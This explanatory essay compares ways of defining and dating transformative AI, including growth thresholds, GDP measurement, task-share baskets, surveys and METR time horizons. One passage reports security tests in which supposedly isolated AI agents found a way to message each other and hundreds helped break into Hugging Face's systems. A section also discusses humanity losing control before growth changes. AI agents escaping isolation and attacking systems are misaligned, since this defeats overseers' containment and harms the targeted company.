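If "precipitates" means "actually causes", the AI of 2026 is transformative and the AI of 2025 is not, even though the 2025 AI would have produced the same result by 2035 if better AI hadn't overtaken it. If the word means "is capable of causing", the AI of 2025 already qualifies. But then older systems might qualify too, such as the AI of 2020 if it would have caused the transition in fifty years, as people slowly built products and institutions around it.

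| AI built in | Time it would need on its own | Year the transition would come |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 years | 2070 |
| 2025 | 10 years | 2035 |
| 2026 | 1 year | 2027 |

With no time limit, transformative AI arrived in 2020, when hardly anything had changed. With a twenty-year limit it arrived in 2025, and with a five-year limit in 2026. Two forecasters who agreed on every figure in the table could therefore give dates six years apart if one set no limit and the other set a limit of five years.

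Both readings have drawbacks. If AI must cause the transition, its status depends on facts about the rest of the world. The AI of 2025 would become transformative if a ban on new models kept the AI of 2026 from being built, though the older system itself would not have changed. If AI only has to be capable of causing the transition, nobody will observe whether a given system could have done so, because developers won't stop improving AI for ten years to see what happens. The older system may also have helped engineers build the newer one, which would make it partly a cause on either reading.

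In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined transformative AI as AI that "leads to" irreversible change, but they later changed the wording to AI with the "potential to lead to" it. The later wording lets people call a system transformative before the transition, when the label could still be useful, but they have to estimate the system's potential and may be wrong.

### Effects assured before they arrive

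Open Philanthropy made a similar distinction. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that the organisation saw a decent chance that AI developments in the next few decades would more or less "lock in" effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though it did not necessarily expect the effects themselves to occur in that time. He compared this with the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual impact "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it had not yet happened.

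Economic statistics from 1810 would have shown little sign of this, because steam's largest contribution to British growth came forty years later. Dating the Industrial Revolution by its effects therefore gives a much later year than dating it by when those effects became inevitable.

Historians can find out when output rose, but even now they cannot confirm that industrialisation became certain in 1810. To do so, they would have to show that no war, famine or political backlash after that year could have stopped it.

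This makes it harder to judge Open Philanthropy's forecast, which Muehlhauser restated as a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI "will be developed by 2036". The world economy could look ordinary in 2036 even if the necessary AI exists and its effects are already assured. If the economy looks extraordinary, people may have to wait decades to learn whether the change lasts. Even a clear outcome would be little evidence of whether a 10% forecast was sound.

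The date when effects become assured still matters most to a funder that wants to influence them, since money spent afterwards comes too late. Open Philanthropy needed only a rough idea of that date, not a threshold that other people could check, to decide whether to start work on AI.

A good legal definition should let a regulator assess a model before its release, and ideally before anyone builds it. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that people may be able to identify transformative AI only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes a similar objection to proposals that would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. It argues that the law has to act before the harm, and that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned concrete precursors.

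Karnofsky later put more weight on capability. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) loosely describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and concentrates on one kind that might do so. Karnofsky called it PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is close to the AI scientists of the 2016 definition, but whether a system qualifies doesn't depend on history crediting the technology it develops.

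Karnofsky expected PASTA to be transformative because the number of human researchers limits how fast new ideas appear. AI systems that could do all the researchers' work, including finding cheaper ways to make more such systems, would remove that limit. More systems would produce more ideas, which would make it possible to build still more systems.

Evaluators could in principle test for PASTA before any transition, but its definition sets no minimum for how much science must speed up. If laboratories automated their work gradually over several decades, progress might continue at a familiar pace even after no human tasks remained. Open Philanthropy's growth-rate definition quantifies the acceleration, but in the world economy rather than in science.

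## A tenfold rise in economic growth as the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified Karnofsky's comparison in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. Cotra used the annual growth rate of gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. That rate had risen from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. The world economy was then growing 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30% a year.

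A tenfold rise in growth is a much more precise threshold than "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", but we still can't always tell from growth statistics whether an AI qualifies. Cotra's definition concerns what would happen if firms used the AI fully, which they may not do. Some of the things that AI makes abundant may also add little to measured GDP.

### How fast is ten times faster

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times:

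**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln (1 + annual growth rate)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 0.1% a year, an economy takes about 700 years to double, and at 1% it takes about 70.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 2 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 33 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 times |

In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said the world economy was doubling about every 25 years. If developers built transformative AI and firms used it fully, the economy would more than double within four years. Cotra called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists thought even 6% growth implausible this century.

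An economy that grew by 15% a year would fall short of Cotra's threshold, even though it would double every five years and hardly anyone living in it would doubt that something enormous had happened. So while crossing the threshold is good evidence of a transformation, slower growth is weak evidence against one.

The cut-off also depends on measuring the Industrial Revolution's effect on growth as a multiple. In absolute terms, growth rose by less than one percentage point, whereas another tenfold rise would add at least 18. A multiple is better for measuring how much faster history moves, but it is sensitive to the starting rate, which nobody knows well. A commenter in a discussion of growth metrics on the Effective Altruism Forum put world population growth at 0.18% a year in the period up to 1700. Unless people were getting poorer, output must have grown at least as fast. Starting from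 0.18%, the rise to 1% is less than sixfold, and applying the same multiple to today's growth would put the cut-off at roughly 11–17%.

### Where such growth could come from

A large one-time saving would not meet this threshold. Suppose AI halved the cost of a fifth of the world's work. The world could then produce about 11% more with the same effort. If firms took ten years to adopt the AI, this would add about one percentage point to annual growth over that decade, and then the extra growth would stop.

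Growth of 20% or 30% needs something that keeps multiplying. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes the simplest case, in which robots can produce everything, including more robots:

**growth = share of output invested in robots × yearly output per robot − share of robots that wear out**

If each robot can produce goods worth one and a half new robots a year, and people invest a fifth of that output in new robots, the robot population grows by 30% a year. If a tenth of the robots also wear out each year, it grows by 20%. The supply of human workers limits growth today because investment can't expand it in the same way.

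Economists' standard models broadly support this reasoning. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not produce it alone. This is a reason for caution about expecting such growth from PASTA, Karnofsky's automated scientists, if the robots needed to act on their discoveries don't exist yet.

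### If firms used AI wherever it was profitable

Cotra added a condition to the tenfold rise: "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". An AI therefore qualifies if such use would raise growth tenfold, even if actual growth stays at 3%.

The condition is justified because governments may keep capable AI out of large parts of the economy. The blog post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* makes this point with the examples of housing and medicine. Without the condition, a ban on AI doctors could stop an AI from counting as transformative even though the AI itself had not changed.

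But the condition makes the definition harder to apply, because what is profitable depends on laws and prices. An AI doctor earns nothing where the law forbids it to practise, so whoever applies the definition must decide whether to ignore such laws. If every firm wanted AI at once, the price of computer chips would rise and some uses would stop being profitable. Firms might also need years to build the factories and robots that would make an AI's designs useful. Two people who agree about an AI's abilities could still disagree about these legal and economic questions.

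Statistics can still confirm that AI is transformative, but they can't show that it isn't. If AI pushed world growth to 25%, it would clearly be transformative. If growth stayed at 3%, a forecaster who had predicted transformative AI by that date could claim that it existed and that firms had failed to use it. A bet or an official forecast would work better without the condition, though the date would then be later whenever adoption was slow.

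### How GDP treats what AI makes abundant

Full use would not remove every problem, because GDP is a strange measure of abundance. Statisticians can't add apples to haircuts, so they calculate how fast the quantity of each good grows and average the results, giving more weight to goods on which people spend more:

**real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)**

In a chained index, the kind American statisticians use for GDP, these weights change as spending changes. Suppose AI doubles the output of certain goods every year while the output of everything else grows by 2%. Growth then depends on the share of spending that goes to the AI-made goods.

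| Share of spending on AI-made goods | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |

Spending on light in Britain eventually shrank as light became cheap. If the same happened with AI-made goods, the economy would move down this table even though AI kept doubling output at the same rate.

The arrival of a new good also usually adds almost nothing to measured growth, however much people come to value it. Nobody spends anything on a good before it exists, so it usually enters the index with a weight near zero. A new good can even lower growth. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. When half of all spending goes on music, the economy grows by 3%. As people lose interest in extra food, music takes up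 nearly all their spending and growth falls towards 1%.

These people have as much food as they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, and they have music too, yet their GDP ends up lower. If the musicians then stopped playing, GDP would fall further. People would have exactly the same food as in an economy that never had quartets, but a lower GDP, so the index depends on the route an economy took as well as on what it now produces.

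Something similar has happened with books. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of copies has grown explosively. Readers spend their money on new books instead, which are still scarce. Trammell built a model in which every good eventually becomes free in this way, and found that measured growth can stay constant throughout.

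Weighting goods by their prices in a fixed year would not solve the problem. Trammell notes that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would soar, but the main result would be free orange juice for people at the beach. A project called GDP-B instead surveys people about how much money they would accept to give up new products, including free ones. This would capture the value of a free product when it first appears. But it would make GDP a reliable measure of welfare only if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same way at every income. In fact, a billionaire spends a smaller share of income on basic food than a poor person does.

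GDP is nevertheless a useful guide to prosperity in most comparisons. Life is generally better in countries with a high GDP than in countries with a low one, and better after a century of growth than before it. Trammell accepts this but points out that these comparisons are between places and dates in actual history. Cotra's threshold uses GDP to distinguish between possible futures with very different technologies, and Trammell thinks GDP is only weakly connected to prosperity in that comparison.

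Trammell estimates a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. In the remaining cases, machines automate everything, but growth still has a one-in-four chance of peaking at or below ten times today's rate. The total chance that growth never rises more than tenfold is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4), or one-half. Trammell stresses that these are rough guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, AI could do all the world's work, with firms using it everywhere, and still fail Cotra's test.

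### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Slow growth can also reflect a real shortage. Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth accelerated, but remarkably slowly, because of what they call weak links, tasks that remain necessary and that no amount of other work can easily replace.

A simple formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a product needs design and testing, and output depends on how productive each is:

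**output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/testing)**

When design and testing productivity are both 1, output is 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes design a thousand times as productive, output is still just under 2, because testing has not improved and limits the total. An AI could therefore be superhuman at half of the work without more than doubling output.

In this case GDP correctly shows that people can't get many more finished products, whereas in Trammell's case they have far more of everything and the index doesn't reflect it. Either case could produce the same low growth rate, so telling them apart requires looking at what people consume.

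### Decisive events before any rise in growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected that even a perfect growth statistic might change too late. He argued that people forecast transformative AI mainly so that they can influence what happens, and that they could lose most of that influence before growth changed at all. He calls the moment of that loss the point of no return. Faster growth and a loss of control would both follow from new AI abilities, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays, so he saw no reason to expect them at the same time.

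Kokotajlo gave several reasons why people might lose control before economic growth accelerates. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant AI adviser, but AI can replace workers throughout the economy only when it costs less than they do. New products and factories take years, while power can change hands quickly, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A government might also keep its best AI to itself and off the market.

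His main historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World economic growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. For people in the conquered countries, a warning based on accelerating growth would have come at least 150 years too late.

The growth figures before 1700 are disputed, and the commenter who listed the population figures thought the world was already speeding up by then. World population grew by 0.41% a year between 1700 and 1820, more than twice as fast as in the preceding period. Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better signal than world GDP, since those countries would probably accelerate first, but he thought most of his argument still held. He also reports a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who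 still expected growth to come first. Christiano argued that companies would develop AI products much faster than past products, so they could use one generation before a substantially better one arrived.

Cotra's condition about use already addresses part of Kokotajlo's objection. An AI that a government hoards would count as transformative if it could raise growth tenfold on the open market. But an AI that was good at politics or war and too expensive for ordinary work would not count, however dangerous it was.

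Growth also has practical advantages over a judgement about who is in control. Governments publish growth figures regularly, using methods similar enough to compare countries, and outsiders can check the figures against electricity use and trade. A government might get away with exaggerating growth by a point or two, but not with reporting 25% in an economy that grew by 3%. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else, which works for planning but not for settling a bet.

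### Mathematics and growth in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, while the economy of the United States, where many of those systems were built, looked fairly normal. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, which would compound to 4.3% if the pace continued for a full year. At 4.3% a year, the American economy would double in about sixteen years, compared with less than four at Cotra's cut-off.

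Single quarters are also a poor guide to the trend. Brown's chart shows an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The figures are also revised after publication. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 four weeks before it was revised by almost a percentage point. A correction of that size matters a great deal to a central bank, but it could hardly affect whether growth has reached 20%.

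Some of the growth came from building AI rather than from using it. In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if the AI inside turns out to be useless. *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) reports that tax cuts and refunds also supported consumer spending, and quotes an economist who expects AI investment to slow in 2027.

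Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better place to look for the effects of using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that US productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised this to 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous twelve years, but today's AI systems arrived partway through the later period.

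Workers' pay and benefits did fall to 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That is the direction Trammell and Korinek's models predict for labour's share under full automation, but the models also predict dramatic growth, and there is no sign of that.

These statistics show that AI had not already raised American growth tenfold. They can't show whether the AI of 2026 would have done so if firms had used it wherever it was profitable. They also include little of the value of the theorems themselves, because proofs that are free to read have no market price.

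### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) suggest why such capable AI has changed the economy so little. They argue that tests measure one AI system at a time, while firms do most of the economy's work. They therefore distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (how well people or AI systems work together).

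In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is calculated with the same formula as in the design and testing example. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would have a competence of 3, so it would outperform any of these workers alone but not the firm.

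Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. As a firm grows, its workers can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information when they hand work over. In the example, output per worker is highest at:

**best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1**

The 1.75, which Imas and colleagues chose for illustration, sets how much firms gain from dividing up the work.

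| Average coordination | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so better coding makes a firm of any size more productive but leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination has modest effects at first and very large ones near 1. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so one giant firm can take over any market with enough demand.

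Imas and colleagues use these two abilities to define four stages of AI and work out what each would do in their example economy, which also includes human coordinators.

| Stage | Skill at tasks | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person working alone, but not better than the best people at every task | At least average, but below 1 | Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30% |
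| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at every task | No higher than 1 | AI firms stay small, and coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Not better than the best people at every task | Above 1 | One AI firm dominates the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than everyone at every task | Above 1 and better than everyone | One AI firm dominates the large market, and all coordinators lose their jobs |

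On this account, AI in 2026 was strong at many tasks but still poor at coordination. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents made planning worse. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. But the test results date from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

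One of their examples could count against them. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents weren't doing their assigned work. But it is hard to see how 700 agents could carry out a joint attack if they were simply bad at cooperating.

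The paper is a theoretical model with invented numbers, and its scenarios are not meant as forecasts. Weak links, slow adoption and the way GDP treats new goods could all produce the same ordinary growth figures, so those figures don't favour the coordination explanation. The model does make some distinctive predictions. Better coordination could create giant AI firms suddenly, but further gains in mathematics or coding alone should not. Imas also expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. Average hourly pay in American businesses still rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though an average could hide falls in particular occupations.

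A coordination score above 1 would be a capability threshold with a clear economic meaning, and AI could cross it before any effect appeared in growth statistics. Crossing it would not necessarily satisfy Cotra's definition, since the economic model doesn't predict how fast the world economy would grow afterwards. Imas acknowledges that most current benchmarks don't measure coordination. Evaluators could start by giving the same large project to teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies of an AI model, and checking whether the output per copy keeps rising.

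## The share of a fixed year's work that AI can do

Growth statistics can understate AI's effect because their weights follow current spending, so work counts for less as it becomes cheaper. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the weights in advance. They list the tasks people did in a chosen year, weight each one by its value that year, and add up the weights of the tasks AI can now do. This fixed-year basket is similar to the one statisticians use to measure inflation, when they price the same groceries, rent and fuel every month.

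A task keeps its original weight in the basket of tasks however cheap or ordinary it becomes. AI's share therefore falls only if AI loses an ability, and people in 2030 and 2050 can calculate the same quantity. The drawback is that the basket gradually stops resembling the work people do.

### From the jobs of 2016 to the tasks of 2020

One part of Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI uses the work people did that year as a fixed benchmark. AI meets it by being able to do the tasks behind either most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages. A lawyer in a rich country counts the same as a farmhand in a poor one by jobs, but could count a hundred times as much by wages. AI that could do most office work but no physical work might therefore meet the wage threshold well before the job threshold.

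Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a scale instead of a single cut-off in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from having a large economic effect to being able to do all mental work. The scale starts at "AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by 2020 economic value)" and ends at 100%.

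A cognitive task, in this definition, is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and the mental side of physical jobs, such as a plumber's interpretation of what they see. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. To "automate" the task, AI also needs enough computing power to run as many copies of itself as it takes to replace everyone doing it. This is a capability definition because nobody has to actually use the AI, although it includes some economic conditions.

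Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through one or two successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. The world economy produced about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so 20% of their work was worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

Davidson guessed that developers would need about 10,000 times as much effective computation to train AI that could do 100% of the work as to train AI that could do 20%. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips. Human investment alone might increase it tenfold every two years, which would close the gap in eight years. AI would also speed up research on chips and algorithms as it took over more tasks, so Davidson's best guess was about five years. When Davidson ran the model with many combinations of assumptions, the median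 was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

People who repeat the definition tend to change it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's online companion page, weights tasks by their share of output in 2020, but a forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives the year as 2022. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the starting point as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs" and leaves out the year. The two-year difference hardly matters, but replacing cognitive tasks with jobs matters much more because it adds physical work such as bricklaying and cleaning. Leaving out the year may also lead readers to assume that the weights are today's.

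### Sixty per cent or nine per cent

An example shows how much the share depends on the year chosen. Suppose people did 100 units of work in the base year, at a price of 1 each. AI then takes over 60 units, and the price of those units falls by 90%. People keep doing the other 40 and start doing 20 units of new work.

| | Units of work | Price per unit | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old work that AI has taken over | 60 | 0.1 | 6 |
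| Old work that people still do | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| New work that people do | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | | 66 |

By base-year weights, AI does 60 of the original 100 units, or 60%. By current spending, it accounts for 6 of 66, or about 9%. A forecaster can use the 60% to measure how much of the work that people used to do can now be done by machines. An investor would use the 9%, which is the share of today's spending on work that goes to AI. An economist would also use the 9%, as the weight for calculating how much the next improvement in AI would add to growth.

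If the price of AI's work then halved again, AI's share of spending would fall to 3 of 63, or about 5%. Anyone who followed only that figure might conclude that AI was losing importance, even though the base-year figure would still be 60%. Davidson expected this kind of decline and noted that it doesn't cancel the gain in total output.

AI's share of spending doesn't have to fall, as the history of light showed. If people responded to the lower price by buying ten times as much of the work AI does, they would spend 60 out of 120 on it, or half. The base-year figure would again be 60%, because it depends on which tasks in the basket AI can do, not on how much of them people now buy. For the same reason, a product that suddenly becomes abundant can't inflate this figure the way it can inflate GDP at fixed prices.

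### Work that disappears and work that is new

A basket fixed in 1800 would be mostly farm work. Machines now do most of that work in rich countries, but people there still have jobs, because they moved into work that the basket doesn't contain. We can therefore learn very little about employment today from the fact that machines can do most of the work of 1800.

Jobs also change while keeping their names. Anthropic's interactive guide *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of nurses. Hardly any of them still write patients' charts by hand, and thirty years ago none monitored patients remotely. If the basket dated from the mid-1990s, an AI would get credit for filling in paper charts but none for remote monitoring.

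The amount of new work can be large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987. From 1987 to 2017, new tasks appeared about half as fast as existing ones were automated. A basket of work frozen in 1947 would have shown machines taking over more and more work for forty years, even though people had about as many tasks to do as before.

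Statisticians could keep the tasks up to date by starting a new basket every ten years. But 40% of the 2030 basket would not mean the same as 40% of the 2020 basket, so a threshold written for one could not simply carry over to the next.

The approach also requires finding out which tasks AI can do, which Davidson lists as a weakness. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) shows how much effort this takes. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to discard tasks on which AI seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time. They then had workers rate AI's output on 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks. A rating of at least 7 counted as good enough to suggest that AI could automate the task. Because of the initial filter, the success rates are shares of the work that language models could plausibly help with,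 and reading them as shares of all work would overestimate what AI can do.

### Tasks and occupations

The share also depends on how finely someone divides the work into tasks. If reviewing a contract is one task, an AI that finds the unusual clauses but can't judge whether they matter gets no credit. If finding and judging are separate tasks, the same AI gets credit for one of them.

Counting whole occupations can change the result even more. Suppose there are ten occupations with ten equally valuable tasks each. If AI can do nine tasks in every occupation, it can do 90% of the tasks but none of the occupations. If the ten tasks it can't do are all in one occupation, it can still do 90% of the tasks, but it can also do nine of the ten occupations.

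*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 wave of AI Impacts' survey, which asked AI researchers separately about tasks and occupations. Their median date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about every task and 69 years later, 2116, when it was about every occupation.

The arithmetic of the ten occupations can't explain this gap. It allows a large difference at 90%, but a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. It's also unlikely that more cautious researchers happened to get the question about occupations, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Differences in adoption shouldn't matter either, because AI Impacts told respondents to the question about occupations to consider only what was feasible and to ignore any advantage people have simply because they are human, as in jury service.

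The two wordings probably made respondents think of different things. Before the question about all occupations, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about surgery may have reminded them how much judgement and physical skill a whole job requires, while "task" may suggest something short and self-contained. The date for occupations is also unstable, since it was 2164 in the 2022 wave and moved 48 years closer within a year.

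The 2023 wave is the newest with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its 2025 *FAQ* on the survey still described those results as "coming soon". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range conveys the researchers' uncertainty better than either median, but someone writing a threshold still has to choose between tasks and occupations.

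Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a newer definition of AGI that uses both. It requires a commercially available AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do nine tasks in each of the ten imaginary occupations would satisfy the rule about tasks, but one that failed every task in one of them would not.

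The institute's definition also limits the cost of running the AI to five times that of human labour, whereas a share of tasks alone sets no limit on cost. It compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025, which fixes the standard of work as well as the list of jobs, so professionals who improve by using AI don't raise the standard AI has to meet. The institute asked when more than half of its expert panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%, and the median date was 2050.

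### How a share of work becomes growth

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm for AI's effects on society, published a model that uses a fixed-year basket to calculate economic growth. Korinek and colleagues take 2024 as their base year, because it was the last before the use of language models spread, and weight each task by its share of American wages. They then separate what AI can reach from what people use it for:

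**share of work AI does = share of work within AI's reach × share of that work people use it for**

In the model, AI could do only cognitive work, which means the tasks of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62.4% of American workers. The table shows the starting point and the three scenarios for the beginning of 2030.

| | Cognitive work within AI's reach | Cognitive work AI does | All human work AI does | Annual GDP growth |
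|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 22% | 2% | 1% | – |
| 2030, modest | 32% | 6% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 2030, substantial | 48% | 19% | 12% | 5.4% |
| 2030, extreme | 80% | 48% | 30% | 15.4% |

The model turns the share of work into a gain in productivity much as growth accounting does:

**productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI does × gain on that work**

In the substantial scenario, labour earns 60% of income, AI does 12% of the work, and the gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, so the same spending produces 57% more. Multiplying the three gives 0.032, or about 3%. GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. Most of this increase comes from capital. When machines replace workers, firms need more machines, and the capital stock grows by an extra 14%.

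In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work and makes it 2.2 times as productive. Productivity rises by about 13%, the capital stock by 56% and GDP by 32%, compared with an economy without AI. The 15% annual growth rate could last only while AI kept taking over more work or doing it more cheaply. Even at that rate, the United States would grow more slowly than the 20–30% that Cotra's definition requires of the world economy.

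AI's share of work in the extreme scenario depends on the total it is measured against. The paper's summary describes AI as doing almost half of today's cognitive work, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported nearly a third of the economy's work. Both are correct. The weights cover only wages, so the figure falls to 18% as a share of everything the economy spent in 2024, including what went to the owners of machines and buildings. A regulation that took effect when AI did "a quarter of the economy's work" could apply or not in the same year, depending on which total it used.

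All three figures measure work that AI does, while Davidson's scale measures work it could do. In this model, AI could do about 22% of cognitive work by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that share from the tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude, giving half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. Davidson's starting point of 20% requires AI that could replace everyone who does that share of the work, so the 22% doesn't show that AI has reached it. It also isn't strong evidence that AI falls short, because the estimate leaves out tasks that AI could do but few people have tried using it for.

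The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults which of eight tasks AI would do as well as a skilled professional by 2030. They converted the answers into a share of work by treating the eight tasks as equal parts of 95% of cognitive work, so writing routine business emails and making a Nobel-level scientific discovery each counted for about 12%. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks, or 71% of cognitive work. The same expectations would have produced a higher figure if the list had included more office chores and fewer scientific breakthroughs.

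Even an accurate share doesn't determine what happens to workers. In the substantial scenario, workers' total income is 1.4% higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues also ran a version in which AI does the same 12% of the work, equally well, but more often replaces people instead of helping them and creates no new tasks for them. In this version, displaced workers also take longer to find other jobs, capital is harder to expand, and workers as a group lose an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

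The scenarios are not forecasts, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them. Some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI's help with research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would let AI do work outside the cognitive occupations.

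### Human working time as the unit

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, which avoids the need to weight tasks by value. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%.

A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Skilled people attempt each task, with extra pay for speed or success, and fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. AI models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit. They succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can estimate the task length at which a model would succeed half the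 time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and it doubled about every seven months.

The choice of 50% matters because requiring higher reliability can make a model's horizon more than five times shorter. According to *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%.

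The gap seems to be wider for a model from 2026. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, a tenfold difference. The article attributes these figures to GPT-6, but they are probably for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, since METR's estimate for that model is also 12 hours. The right reliability level depends on the purpose. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may accept an AI that succeeds half the time, while a firm that wants to stop checking needs much more than 80%.

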